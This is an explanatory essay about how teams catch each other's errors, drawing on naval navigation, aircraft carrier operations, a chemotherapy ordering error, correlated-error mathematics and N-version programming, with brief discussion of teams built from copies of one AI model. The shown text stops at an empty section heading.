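# Overlapping knowledge and error catching in teams of people and AI

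## What overlapping knowledge in a team is, and how AI enters the team

Overlapping knowledge in a team is knowledge of one member's task that another member with a different job also has. Its main use is catching mistakes. In one incident at sea, a ship was directly west of a harbor entrance at noon when someone asked a novice navigator how far west it could go and still be back in harbor by 1600. The novice measured the distance the ship covers in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbor entrance, reaching a point far west of the ship. A more experienced quartermaster (a sailor who specializes in navigation) was watching and objected that the ship could not go that far west and be back by 1600. The novice had found the point four hours from harbor but had forgotten that the ship also needed time to get there.

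Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, use the incident to identify what the quartermaster needed in order to help. He had to know the right method, which is to start with the four hours, subtract the time the ship needs to return from its current position, and go west for half of what remains. (A ship already one hour out has three hours left after allowing for the return, so it can go west for another hour and a half.) He also had to follow the novice's reasoning well enough to see where it was heading. Crews get this kind of help sometimes by design and sometimes as a by-product of how people move up from one job to the next. AI systems now do part of the work in some teams, and how much of this help will remain is an open question.

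### Detecting an error and putting it right

A team is a group whose members depend on one another's work to produce a common result. Error detection is noticing that an action or result is not what it should be, and error correction is putting it right. People may diagnose how an error arose before correcting it, but they often skip this step. According to Seifert and Hutchins, detecting an error requires access to the mistaken action or some trace of it, knowledge of the process or at least an expectation about its outcome, spare attention, and a perspective from which the discrepancy stands out. A member's horizon of observation is the part of the team's work that the member can see or hear. A member is unlikely to catch a colleague's error without both access to the work or its results and enough knowledge to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

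Overlapping knowledge is one kind of redundancy, which means that more than one person or component can do or check the same thing, so that one failure need not become a failure of the whole. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of flight operations on US aircraft carriers, uses a distinction from organization theory between duplication, where two units perform the same function, and overlap, where two units have some functional areas in common. A spare radar antenna is an example of duplication, while overlapping knowledge is a form of overlap. This knowledge is easy to carry but hard to inspect because it is in people's heads.

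### Same task, checker, or different jobs

A team can check its work by having two people do the same task separately. If their answers differ, at least one answer is wrong, and the team knows it has a problem before anyone has found the cause. This takes twice the labor, and when the two disagree, someone still has to decide between their answers.

A team can also have one person do the task and another check it. Some naval ships have an officer or sailor serve as "evaluator", a qualified navigator who watches how the others do the calculations but does none of them. Seifert and Hutchins see the same strategy in the roles of a ship's captain and the senior captain in an airline cockpit. They point out that the team loses a capable worker this way, and that an evaluator who judges the finished product may find an error much later than someone who was working with the numbers along the way.

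The remaining possibility is to give people different jobs and let their knowledge partly overlap, as it did for the quartermaster and the novice. Rochlin and colleagues describe an elaborate case on aircraft carriers. A landing aircraft catches one of several cables that lie across the deck, and the engine connected to that cable absorbs the pull. There are four engines, in different compartments, and for each landing separate crews set all four by hand to suit the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft. Meanwhile, as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the communications net, most of them with other work to do, and they react when they hear something that does not fit. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, which required about a million settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft.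 Rochlin and colleagues credit the built-in redundancies and the crew's "cross-familiarity with each other's jobs".

The carrier uses separate crews, people whose task is to verify, and listeners who happen to know the job all at once, so the million settings can't show which of these arrangements deserves the credit. Still, a ship has a reason to rely on overlap. Bunks are scarce and the Navy can't simply add staff, so it helps when people with other primary jobs can also notice mistakes.

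Overlapping knowledge has drawbacks. A wide horizon of observation brings distraction, and teaching people parts of each other's jobs takes training time. Sharing responsibility can also lead to social loafing, a drop in each person's effort. For example, each listener on the net may relax a little because eleven others are listening too.

### Why a second checker can add nothing

Weingart and Jacobson (2013), in *Right Regimen, Wrong Cancer*, describe a 48-year-old man who entered hospital for his fourth round of chemotherapy for metastatic penile cancer. His regimen lasted three days. The oncology fellow, a specialist in training, mistakenly used a paper order form for germ cell cancer, which listed the same three drugs at a higher dose over five days. The senior oncologist on the ward, who had not met the patient before and knew less about penile cancer, co-signed the order. A chemotherapy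 nurse and a chemotherapy pharmacist checked it against details such as allergies, kidney function and body surface area and approved it, presumably because a properly completed order for the wrong disease passes those checks. Meanwhile, the general medical team kept copying into the record an older note that gave the correct three-day plan. On the fourth morning, a nurse told the patient that she was about to give him more chemotherapy. He had been through this three times and was expecting to go home, so he asked to see the oncologists, who then found the mistake. He came to no harm.

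Several qualified people looked at that order, and for this particular mistake they were worth about as much as one. They had different titles, but nobody compared the order with the plan for this patient. The patient knew no pharmacology. He did know what his own treatment had looked like, and that was the piece of knowledge that counted. (Weingart and Jacobson warn against relying on this, since many patients would not notice or would not dare to speak.)

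Suppose two checkers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, the second will catch nine of the ten errors in every hundred that the first misses, leaving one. If the second misses exactly what the first misses, all ten get through, the same as with one checker, even though each checker is as accurate as before. Checkers' errors are independent when one checker's mistake on a case makes another's no more likely, and correlated when they tend to fall on the same cases. Most real teams are somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. This can be described by the effective number of checkers, which is how many independent checkers of the same accuracy would all fail together as rarely as the team does. A team of four may have an effective number not far above one.

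People's errors can correlate because some cases are hard for everybody, or because people share a method or information. Sharing a method does not always have the same effect as sharing information. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzes the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions and the accuracy of each person, forecasters who had received the same randomly assigned training were wrong together no more often than forecasters with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, and for groups of three the figure was 1.21. People may have ended up on the same team for reasons that also made them err alike, so the team result is only an association. But it fits the chemotherapy case,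 where the senior doctor had the fellow's completed order in front of him when he signed.

### Language models, agents and copies

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. What it has learned is stored in a fixed set of numbers called weights. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to determine the next step. An agent can search files, run calculations, operate equipment, and send messages to people and other agents.

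A developer can run the same model many times and give each run its own instructions. A team whose AI members are copies of one model is a clone team, and a team whose AI members are different models is a mixed-model team. Members of a clone team can have different jobs and see different documents, so their horizons of observation can differ, but their underlying knowledge is the same because they share the same weights. Their answers can still differ, because models normally choose words with some randomness and because different instructions can lead one copy to look where another did not. One copy can therefore catch another's slip, but it is much less likely to catch something false that the model has learned, because every copy has learned it.

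The result about forecasters with the same training gives little reassurance about copies of the same model. A forecasting course adds only a little to what each adult has learned from separate schooling, work and reading, whereas two copies of a model have had all the same training.

### How AI enters the team

In some teams, AI replaces one of two checkers. For example, one radiologist and a program may read each X-ray where two radiologists used to. The two checkers' errors may then overlap more or less than before, so the first thing to find out is whether the program misses what the remaining radiologist misses. The radiologist may also behave differently. Automation bias is following or relying on an automated aid without checking it against other available information, and a radiologist who sees the program's result before looking at the image may end up repeating it. The pair might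 therefore do worse than the two radiologists did, even if the program is more accurate than the radiologist it replaced.

In other teams, AI does part of the work and a smaller crew oversees the whole, with no direct replacement for the missing members. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, argues that automation does more than swap machine work for human work: it changes the task, creates new ways to go wrong, and delays the moment at which anyone can detect an error and recover. Whether the smaller crew notices a machine's mistake depends on who still knows the machine's part of the job and sees enough of it.

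Seifert and Hutchins point out that a working team must also train new members, because experts leave and novices arrive. They add that most of the errors a navigation team catches are caught by people who once did the job in which the error arose. If a machine does the beginners' work, the next generation of seniors may never have done it. The loss would show up years after the change, which would make it hard to measure. Even if many people remain on the team, a flaw in a system that advises all of them can push them into the same mistake, as *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) points out, and can leave them confident about it.

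Finally, one model may fill many roles. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) describe a team of agents that ran experiments under a single scientist's direction at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. One agent operated the instrument, another analyzed the data, another chose where to measure next and another wrote reports, while a lead agent turned the scientist's aims into tasks. Plain-language instructions and access to the right software define each agent's role, so a builder can run all the roles on one model or on several.

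Over three sessions, between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI. This includes any correction where one participant reported a problem and another repaired it, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent caught an error because it understood another's job. In a clone team, where the checker is a copy of the worker, it is also unclear what errors the checker could catch that the worker could not.

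### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers who observe a ship's bridge can see how an error came to light, who spoke up and what that person knew. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high error rates inside navigation teams, but the teams corrected nearly all of the errors internally, so the finished work did not show how common they had been. Seifert and Hutchins acknowledged that they could not quantify the trade-offs. Observers also cannot compare a crew with an otherwise identical one whose members do not know each other's jobs.

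A theoretical model can stand in for that second ship. We can use it to calculate how often a group will fail together if its errors correlate to a given degree, and the results can be surprising. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) reports simulations of communicating groups in which more communication was not always better. But theory alone can't establish how strongly errors correlate in an actual team.

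Experimenters can randomly assign people to learn a teammate's job or not, then plant errors and count how many the participants find. Random assignment is the best way to establish that overlapping knowledge caused people to catch errors. But the tasks are short and simplified, and the participants have often met only that morning. Hutchins calls it "notoriously difficult" to carry laboratory findings over to real settings. The gap may be narrower for AI agents, since the model tested can be the same one that later does the job.

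Workplace error counts are more realistic than experiments, but they are incomplete. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported that one center gave 105,187 doses of chemotherapy over six years and recorded 998 errors, of which 250 reached the patient. Staff therefore caught about three quarters of the recorded errors, but the 998 excludes any error that nobody noticed. On aircraft carriers, the records leave out the errors that people did catch. Rochlin and colleagues note that a wrong setting corrected in time is not a reportable incident, so the Navy's records can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

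Trials in working conditions come closest to showing managers what happens to patients or passengers if the second checker is removed. A good trial randomly assigns cases to the old or new arrangement. The result holds for the system and staff in the trial, and a trial that measures only the outcome cannot show whether the new pair did well because the person and the machine made independent errors or because the machine was very good. Serious failures are also rare, so a trial needs a great many cases to rule out a small increase in harm.

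## How ship navigation teams were seen to catch each other's errors

On the open sea, one person can usually navigate a naval ship by keeping a plot of where it has been and where it is heading. The conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements, relies on this plot. Near a harbor the calculations can become too much for one person, and a team takes over. Hutchins came across these teams almost by accident in November 1980, when he boarded a US Navy ship to find out what its steam engine operators knew. After most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the bridge for the last hours of the voyage, partly to get some fresh air. He logged engine and helm commands there, but the navigation team interested him more, and in 1984, as a research psychologist in a Navy laboratory, he went back to sea to study navigation.

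Hutchins and Seifert watched teams at work on several ships during real operations, not simulations. They took notes every time, made long audio recordings aboard two ships, and recorded sound and video aboard another. Hutchins had also navigated at sea for many years, which must have helped him recognize the errors he heard.

Seifert and Hutchins write that the teams detected and corrected "virtually all" of their many errors, but neither their 1988 report nor the 1989 conference paper that followed gives a figure for this. Both also lack a count of errors or of hours observed, and a rule for what counted as an error. The phrase is valuable as the judgment of two careful observers, but it is not a measurement.

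They attribute the many errors to the constant arrival of beginners. Newcomers can't learn in school how to work with the rest of the team, so they learn it on the job and make mistakes as they do. A team that made no errors would probably have no beginners, and the Navy could not sustain that for long.

### Why navigators draw three lines

The team's basic calculation is the position fix, and its geometry helps the team catch errors. A bearing is the direction of a landmark from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north. An observer on one side of the ship looks at a landmark, such as a lighthouse, through a telescopic sight, reads the three-digit bearing from a scale, and reports it. The plotter then draws a line on the chart through the lighthouse in the reported direction. The ship must be somewhere on that line.

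Two bearing lines are enough to give a position, but a fix always has three. Two lines will cross somewhere even if one bearing is wrong, so the plotter has no reason to doubt the position they give. A third line should pass through the same point. In practice the three never meet exactly and leave a small triangle, which grows if one bearing is wrong. For a landmark five nautical miles away, an error of two degrees moves the line about 350 yards sideways at the ship. An error of ten degrees moves it almost nine tenths of a nautical mile, which the plotter can hardly overlook.

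A large triangle is a sign of an error but doesn't identify the wrong bearing. Each pair of lines crosses at one corner, and any of the three corners could be the ship's true position. To choose among them, the plotter needs more information, such as the last fix, the depth of the water, or a second sighting.

The method also depends on the bearings having independent errors. If the gyrocompass, the instrument from which the observers get their directions, is two degrees off, all three lines swing by two degrees in the same direction. Usually they still form a triangle, but if the ship and the three landmarks happen to lie on one circle, the lines meet at a single wrong point. (The angle between any two lines stays the same, so their crossing slides along the circle through the ship and those two landmarks, and in this case it is the same circle for every pair.) The plotter would then see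 a better fix than usual, and the team could find the error only by using information that does not come from the gyrocompass, even if all three observers had read their scales correctly.

### What a person needs to notice an error

Geometry reveals only some kinds of mistake. Detecting the rest depends on the four conditions from Seifert and Hutchins: access, knowledge or expectation, attention, and perspective. Any one of these can be missing when the other three are present.

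Access, meaning what each person can see or hear, limits which errors that person can catch. University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's fieldwork for workplace designers, describes a team of up to ten people in four connected areas: the charthouse, the pilothouse, and a sighting position on each side of the ship. Senior members work close enough to the others to oversee them, and voice channels connect the areas. However, the plotter can't see an observer misread the scale, because the plotter receives only the number. Seifert and Hutchins therefore expect people to notice more errors when more of the work happens where others can watch or overhear it.

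The quartermaster who stopped the novice from sailing too far west understood the process, because he knew how to work out a turning point. But an expectation about the result can be enough to catch an error. A plotter who has just fixed the ship's position knows roughly where it should be three minutes later, and can reject a fix on the far side of the channel without knowing how the observer went wrong. In the 1989 version of this condition, Seifert and Hutchins mention only knowledge of the outcome. The difference matters when crediting overlapping knowledge with catching an error, because a person can have good expectations about a result and know nothing about the job that produced it.

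The tools also affect how much a listener has to know. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter that Hutchins published in 1990, describes the "three minute rule". Navigators take the number of yards the ship has traveled in three minutes and divide by 100 to get its speed in knots. The rule works because one knot is about 2,000 yards an hour, or about 100 yards in three minutes, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. Hutchins argues that such tools turn a hard problem into one with an obvious answer. An easy calculation is also easy to check, so a colleague who hears "1,500 yards" and "12 knots" will probably object.

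Seifert and Hutchins saw people catch many errors simply by monitoring those around them, and each member seemed to feel responsible for any part of the work he could contribute to. This kind of help takes spare attention, which runs short under pressure. People stressed by a heavy workload may make more errors and have less attention left for anyone else's. The team is therefore likely to lose some of its protection when a ship in a narrow channel needs it most.

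Perspective is the least obvious of the four. An observer and a plotter handle the same number, but to the observer it may be only three digits from a scale, while the plotter has to turn it back into a direction. Say a ship is heading north and the observer on the right-hand side reports 270, which is due west. A landmark in that direction would be on the other side of the ship, so if he thinks of the number as a direction, he will see at once that it is impossible. Seifert and Hutchins found that observers often worked as "meter readers" and missed errors of a kind they were able to recognize. They knew what the plotter did with the numbers but had little reason to think about it, so they did not always use the knowledge they shared with him.

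### The career path and the path of the data

Novices start with the simplest jobs in the team, gathering data. As they improve, they move on to processing it, and others take their old places. The data moves in the same direction, from the observers to the plotter, so an error made at the start moves toward people who used to do that job. Seifert and Hutchins call this arrangement especially favorable, but add that such teams don't have to work this way and that apparently nobody intended it.

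Having taken bearings earlier in their careers seems to help plotters diagnose errors more than detect them. A plotter trained ashore who had never taken a bearing would still notice when the lines on the chart formed a large triangle. But he would have less idea of what had gone wrong, such as whether the observer had swapped two digits or sighted the wrong tower. Seifert and Hutchins think that familiarity with a task helps a person reconstruct someone else's reasoning and find where it went astray.

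Overlapping knowledge also lets team members help each other. The AcaWiki summary reports that the real division of labor on the bridge differed greatly from the official one because members often helped with each other's tasks. According to the St Andrews account, senior members could do the junior jobs when needed. Hutchins argued in the 1990 chapter that this distribution of knowledge made the team "very robust in the face of individual component failure".

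The overlap runs mostly in one direction, though. The plotter has worked as an observer and can recognize an observer's mistakes, but fewer people have the experience to recognize the plotter's. Seifert and Hutchins don't discuss this asymmetry, but it follows from their description, and it leaves the most senior members with the least protection. A junior member who does see a mistake must also be willing to tell a senior. APSF (2003), the newsletter of a foundation for patient safety in anesthesia, describes a failure to speak up aboard the US submarine *Greeneville*, which struck a Japanese ship while surfacing in 2001. The sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required it.

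Navigation teams were better at correcting errors than at teaching people not to repeat them. Some of the feedback Seifert and Hutchins heard was only a complaint with no content or an order to do better. The person who caught the error usually had his own job to do and no time to explain, and sometimes he had no good way to communicate an explanation. An apprentice system, where two people do the work of one, leaves more room for teaching. The navigation team gives up some of that teaching to keep everyone working.

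Even so, a correction can teach people other than its target. Team members who overhear it learn about a job they may do next, or get practice correcting a job they have already done. This leads to a question that UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a reading guide to Hutchins's book, asks its students: why might a team be better off with some errors than with none? Errors caught in time are chances to teach, and the teaching produces the next generation of people who can catch errors. The argument works only while nearly all the errors are harmless, and on a ship in a channel one uncorrected mistake can do enough harm to outweigh many lessons.

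### What the checking costs

The evaluator shows the trade-off most clearly. If he joined in the calculations, the team might make fewer errors but would probably catch fewer of those it made. His main contribution is to check whether the result fits the world outside, for example whether the coast looks as it should from the position on the chart. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody would reliably do this without him. By making this check, he could catch the gyrocompass error that left a perfect fix on the chart.

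Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, a thesis about the two-pilot crews of Apache attack helicopters, discusses several of the political scientist Scott Sagan's objections to redundancy, including that organizations tend to use spare capacity to get more done rather than keep it in reserve, and that backups hide the failures they compensate for. The second objection applies well to navigation teams. A captain who looks only at the chart does not know how often his observers misread their scales, and may conclude that he can manage with a smaller team.

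Sagan's remaining objection is that redundant parts are often less independent than their designers believe, and this applies directly to people with overlapping knowledge. Bakx interviewed six of the nine pilots in one unit and five senior staff, and asked the pilots to recall times when one crew member had stepped in or corrected the other. She concluded that crews check each other extensively, but that nobody should trust this checking blindly. Two pilots with the same training can predict each other's actions, which they need to do to cooperate, but their similarity also makes it harder for either to bring a fresh view when the other has gone wrong. Her evidence is what the pilots remembered, supplemented by observation and mission tapes, and it can't show how often both missed the same thing.

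Seifert and Hutchins suggested that the gyrocompass display the full 360-degree circle instead of part of it, so that observers would think in directions and notice impossible readings. They also pointed out that an observer who knows which readings are plausible may start to see the reading he expects. If the plotter is wrong about where the ship is and the observer shares his mistake, a surprising bearing is the team's best chance of finding out, but the observer may dismiss it or read the scale again until it fits. He will make fewer careless errors, but those he still makes will more often agree with the plotter's. Whether the team gains depends on which sort of error does more harm, and Seifert and Hutchins leave the choice to the designer.

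Distraction and training time are more ordinary drawbacks. The promotion system reduces the training time, because the plotter learned about bearings when his job was to take them.

### Overlapping duties on aircraft carriers

While Hutchins was studying the bridge, Rochlin and colleagues were studying two aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*. They followed the ships under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific. They also found overlapping knowledge, which came largely from the way the Navy moves people around. Nearly all of a carrier's crew changes about every forty months. One junior officer told the researchers, "As soon as you learn 90% of your job, it's time to move on." The Navy trains its officers as generalists, and many have served on other carriers in other jobs. A typical lieutenant commander is learning his present job, training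 his juniors, and picking up what he can about the job he expects next.

Rochlin and colleagues say this turnover causes confusion and loses hard-won improvements, but they also credit it with much of the ships' reliability. Constant retraining keeps people from growing complacent, newcomers question old habits, and most officers could take over several tasks besides their own in an emergency.

During a carrier landing, the talk on the communications nets is hardly coherent to an outsider. Rochlin and colleagues describe experienced crew members as monitoring it for deviations from the routine they expect, rather than following it word for word. To do this, a listener needs a detailed expectation of how someone else's job should sound, which he can only get by learning something about that job. He also needs permission to act when he notices a deviation. On the flight deck, even the lowest-ranking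 sailor has the authority and the duty to halt operations when he sees danger, and nobody punishes him if he turns out to be wrong.

If a crew sets a cable's engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear the hook off the plane, and if the setting is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. Experienced crew estimated that six or seven errors this serious had happened across the US fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings. They also noted that because four separate teams set the four engines, all four could be wrong together only if the tower gave them the wrong figure, so the Navy had put further cross-checks at that step.

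The one-in-a-million figure covers only errors that got through, so very different crews could produce it. One crew might make a wrong setting once in a thousand and catch all but one in a thousand of those. Another might make one in a hundred thousand and catch nine out of ten. The first crew would owe its record mainly to checking, the second mainly to careful work. Nobody recorded the corrected errors, so we can't tell which kind of crew the *Enterprise* had.

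Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, used aircraft carriers to illustrate a more abstract theory. (Roberts had worked on the earlier carrier study.) They describe a crew's "collective mind" as a pattern of "heedful interrelations", where heedful means roughly careful and attentive. Each person keeps in mind how everyone's actions fit together in the whole system and shapes their own work to suit it. McKinley, Wood and Moon (2011) give the recovery of fighter aircraft on a flight deck as an example of what such a pattern can reliably achieve. In an article about the Mann Gulch forest fire, Weick imagines the extreme case, a group in which every member could credibly take over any vacated role.

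According to the theory, knowledge of a colleague's job protects the team only if people keep using it, and they may use it more on some days than on others. The term "cross-familiarity" leaves out this condition, which fits the bearing observers who knew what their numbers meant but didn't think about it. Weick and Roberts predict that organizational errors fall as heedful interrelating increases, but their flight deck example illustrates their concepts and can't test the prediction. A test would need to compare error counts between crews with more and less heed, and to measure heed independently of the errors.

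### What these studies leave open

With no comparison team, it is hard to separate the effect of overlapping knowledge from that of other safeguards. Every navigation team had people who had risen through the ranks, but every team also used the three-line fix, and some had an evaluator. In a forum thread called *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a commenter who saw US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 describes another safeguard. While the bridge team took visual bearings, a second team in the ship's combat information center plotted the position by radar, both for comparison and as an immediate backup if visibility dropped. This is one person's recollection, though another user replied that Hutchins does mention the center in his book. If the recollection is right, the ship had a second position from different instruments, which is a different kind of protection from having a plotter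 who used to be an observer.

Teams with overlapping knowledge caught their errors, but teams without it might also have done so if they kept the other safeguards. Seifert and Hutchins have better evidence about individual cases. When the quartermaster corrects the novice, we can see what he knew and why it let him object. This is good evidence that overlapping knowledge can help a team catch an error, but we can learn little from it about how many more errors get through when that knowledge is missing. To measure that, researchers have to vary what crew members know about each other's jobs, as they have done in cross-training experiments.

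Errors that nobody noticed can make a team's catch rate look too high. If researchers record 100 errors and see the team correct 98, the catch rate appears to be 98%. If another 20 errors escaped both the team and the researchers, the true rate is about 82%. Recordings help because researchers can replay them. But the reading on a bearing scale has changed by the next sighting, and according to the St Andrews account, the work aims at one permanent record, the position on the chart. A tape preserves the number a crew member reported, but it shows what he should have reported only if the camera happened to be on the scale.

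It is hard to imagine a large navigation error staying hidden from everyone, because it would distort the triangle, conflict with the next fix, or eventually put the ship on the rocks. The claim of "virtually all" is therefore believable for errors big enough to endanger the ship, but much less certain for small ones. An error that everyone on the team shared would be the hardest to see, and an observer who had learned navigation the same way might share it too.

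Another weakness of the carrier evidence is that it covers only part of what a carrier does. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on such organizations, points out that the original researchers studied subunits that were not necessarily representative of the whole. Flight operations are essential to a carrier, but its crew also has to navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed about six thousand people. Rochlin and colleagues mention in a note that the *Enterprise*, the ship with the spotless record of cable settings, had recently run aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. The spotless record and the grounding both occurred under the same Navy rotation of officers and much the same culture. Rochlin and colleagues suspect that an unusually demanding exercise was partly to blame for the grounding.

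A successful organization may also keep practices that aren't useful. The book tells of an inspecting officer who asked what one step in a gun drill was for. Nobody could explain it until a veteran of the First World War watched the drill and recognized that the man was going through the motions of holding the horses.

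## What a second checker is worth when errors are shared

The crews on ships and aircraft carriers caught one another's mistakes, but nobody recorded how often two people missed the same one, so we can't work out what a second checker was worth. That calculation needs only how often each checker misses an error and how strongly their misses are correlated.

### The chance that both checkers miss

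If two checkers each miss an error with probability p, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p × p. Two checkers who each miss one error in five would then let 4% of errors through.

To allow for shared errors, score a checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The score has an average of p and a variance (its average squared distance from that average) of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two checkers' scores, which is positive when they tend to miss the same errors, equals the chance that both miss minus p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation, ρ:

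ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving this for the chance that both miss gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the result for independent checkers, and the ρp(1 − p) term is what shared errors add. For p = 0.2, they add 0.16ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Both wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 36% |
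| 0.5 | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

At ρ = 0.5, the second checker still stops 8 of the 20 errors in every hundred that get past the first. An independent checker would stop 16, so the correlation halves the benefit, and in general a correlation of ρ reduces the benefit by a fraction ρ. But three times as many errors get through as independence predicts, and this ratio grows as the checkers improve. If each misses one error in a hundred and ρ is only 0.1, about 11 errors in ten thousand get past both, where independence predicts one. That second checker is still useful to a manager who only wants fewer errors, but a manager who has promised a regulator one in ten thousand would exceed that rate about elevenfold.

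### When one error is enough

Two people can also share a job that fails if either of them is wrong. Suppose a drug dose depends on a patient's weight and kidney function, and a different person measures each. If each person is wrong for 20% of patients and their errors are independent, the dose is wrong for 36% of patients (assuming two errors never cancel out). If their errors always fall on the same patients, the dose is wrong for only 20%, because two errors on the same patient make one dose wrong.

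In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater prove that correlated errors help when two errors together do less harm than they would separately, and hurt when two errors together do more. Correlated errors hurt in checking, because a miss is harmless as long as someone else catches the error.

Real checkers also raise false alarms, so they face both cases at once. If either checker can stop the work, the last column of the table applies to false alarms, and two checkers who think alike will interrupt the work less often than two who don't, but they will also miss more errors together. The Navy accepts the interruptions on carrier flight decks, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can halt operations.

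We can't judge whether a pair of checkers is good enough from their accuracy alone. Suppose a pair gains 1 point if at least one checker is right and loses 10 points if both are wrong. If each checker is right 80% of the time, the pair gains 0.56 points on average when their errors are independent and loses 1.2 points when their errors are fully shared. Beaumaster and Schrater prove that whenever errors interact like this, and being wrong about everything does net harm, no rule based on accuracy alone can make the right decision for every team.

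### Why people who work separately fail together

Engineers have long used spare parts to make hardware reliable, which works because one pump usually wears out independently of the next. Software faults come from design rather than wear, so a second copy of a program fails on the same inputs as the first. N-version programming is an attempt to avoid this, in which several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. Its proponents hoped that people who worked separately would make unrelated mistakes.

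Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, explained why separate work is not enough. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked, for each possible input, what proportion of their programs would fail on it. Call this proportion the input's difficulty. Now draw two programmers at random and let them work without any contact. On an input with difficulty 0.6, both programs fail with probability 0.36. On an input with difficulty 0.1, it is 0.01. The overall chance that both fail is the average of the squared difficulty, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

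P(both fail) = p² + variance of the difficulty

The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty makes them fail together more often, and the variance replaces ρp(1 − p) in the earlier formula.

If two thirds of cases are so easy that nobody misses them, and each of two checkers independently misses 60% of the hard third, each checker misses 20% of all cases. Both miss the same 36% of the hard cases, or 12% of all cases, which matches the ρ = 0.5 row of the table. Their errors are correlated because the same cases are hard for both, which can happen even if they had different teachers and have never met.

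A majority vote does even worse on this set. The typical checker is wrong on a hard case, so at least two out of three are wrong on about 65% of hard cases. The majority is therefore wrong on 21.6% of all cases, slightly more than a single checker, and this figure climbs toward a third as voters are added. Eckhardt and Lee give a formula for the majority's error rate with any number of programs and any spread of difficulty. They asked whether there is a best number of programs, beyond which adding more does harm. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide, because the chance of a shared failure varies from input to input.

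Eckhardt and Lee assume that the programmers have no contact. People who see each other's work, like the two doctors in the chemotherapy case, can make the same mistake even on an easy problem.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because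 a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. For every input, Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a tenth as many.

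Some of the mistakes suggest what makes a case hard. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. Neither mistake came from the specification. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the common faults appeared at both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them either. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

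Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually on too small a problem, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the common faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults misses some shared failures. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to the one their critics recommended. One of those critics took part in the analysis, which led to the same conclusion as theirs.

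Redundancy still helps when errors are shared. Knight and Leveson report that a single program in their experiment failed on 0.0007 of the inputs on average, and a vote among three programs failed on 0.00004, about a seventeenth as often. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate to a thirtieth, from 0.006 to 0.0002. But if the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been independent, three voting programs would have failed on one or two inputs in a million, rather than about forty.

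Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used. Their programmers were students, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. When a system must be extremely reliable, joint failures are also too rare to observe. US aviation rules require critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in that range.

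The cost of writing a program several times used to hold back N-version programming. Language models have made programs cheap to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with many versions of one specification. If a single model writes all the versions, they share that model's training as well as the specification.

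### Checkers who find different things hard

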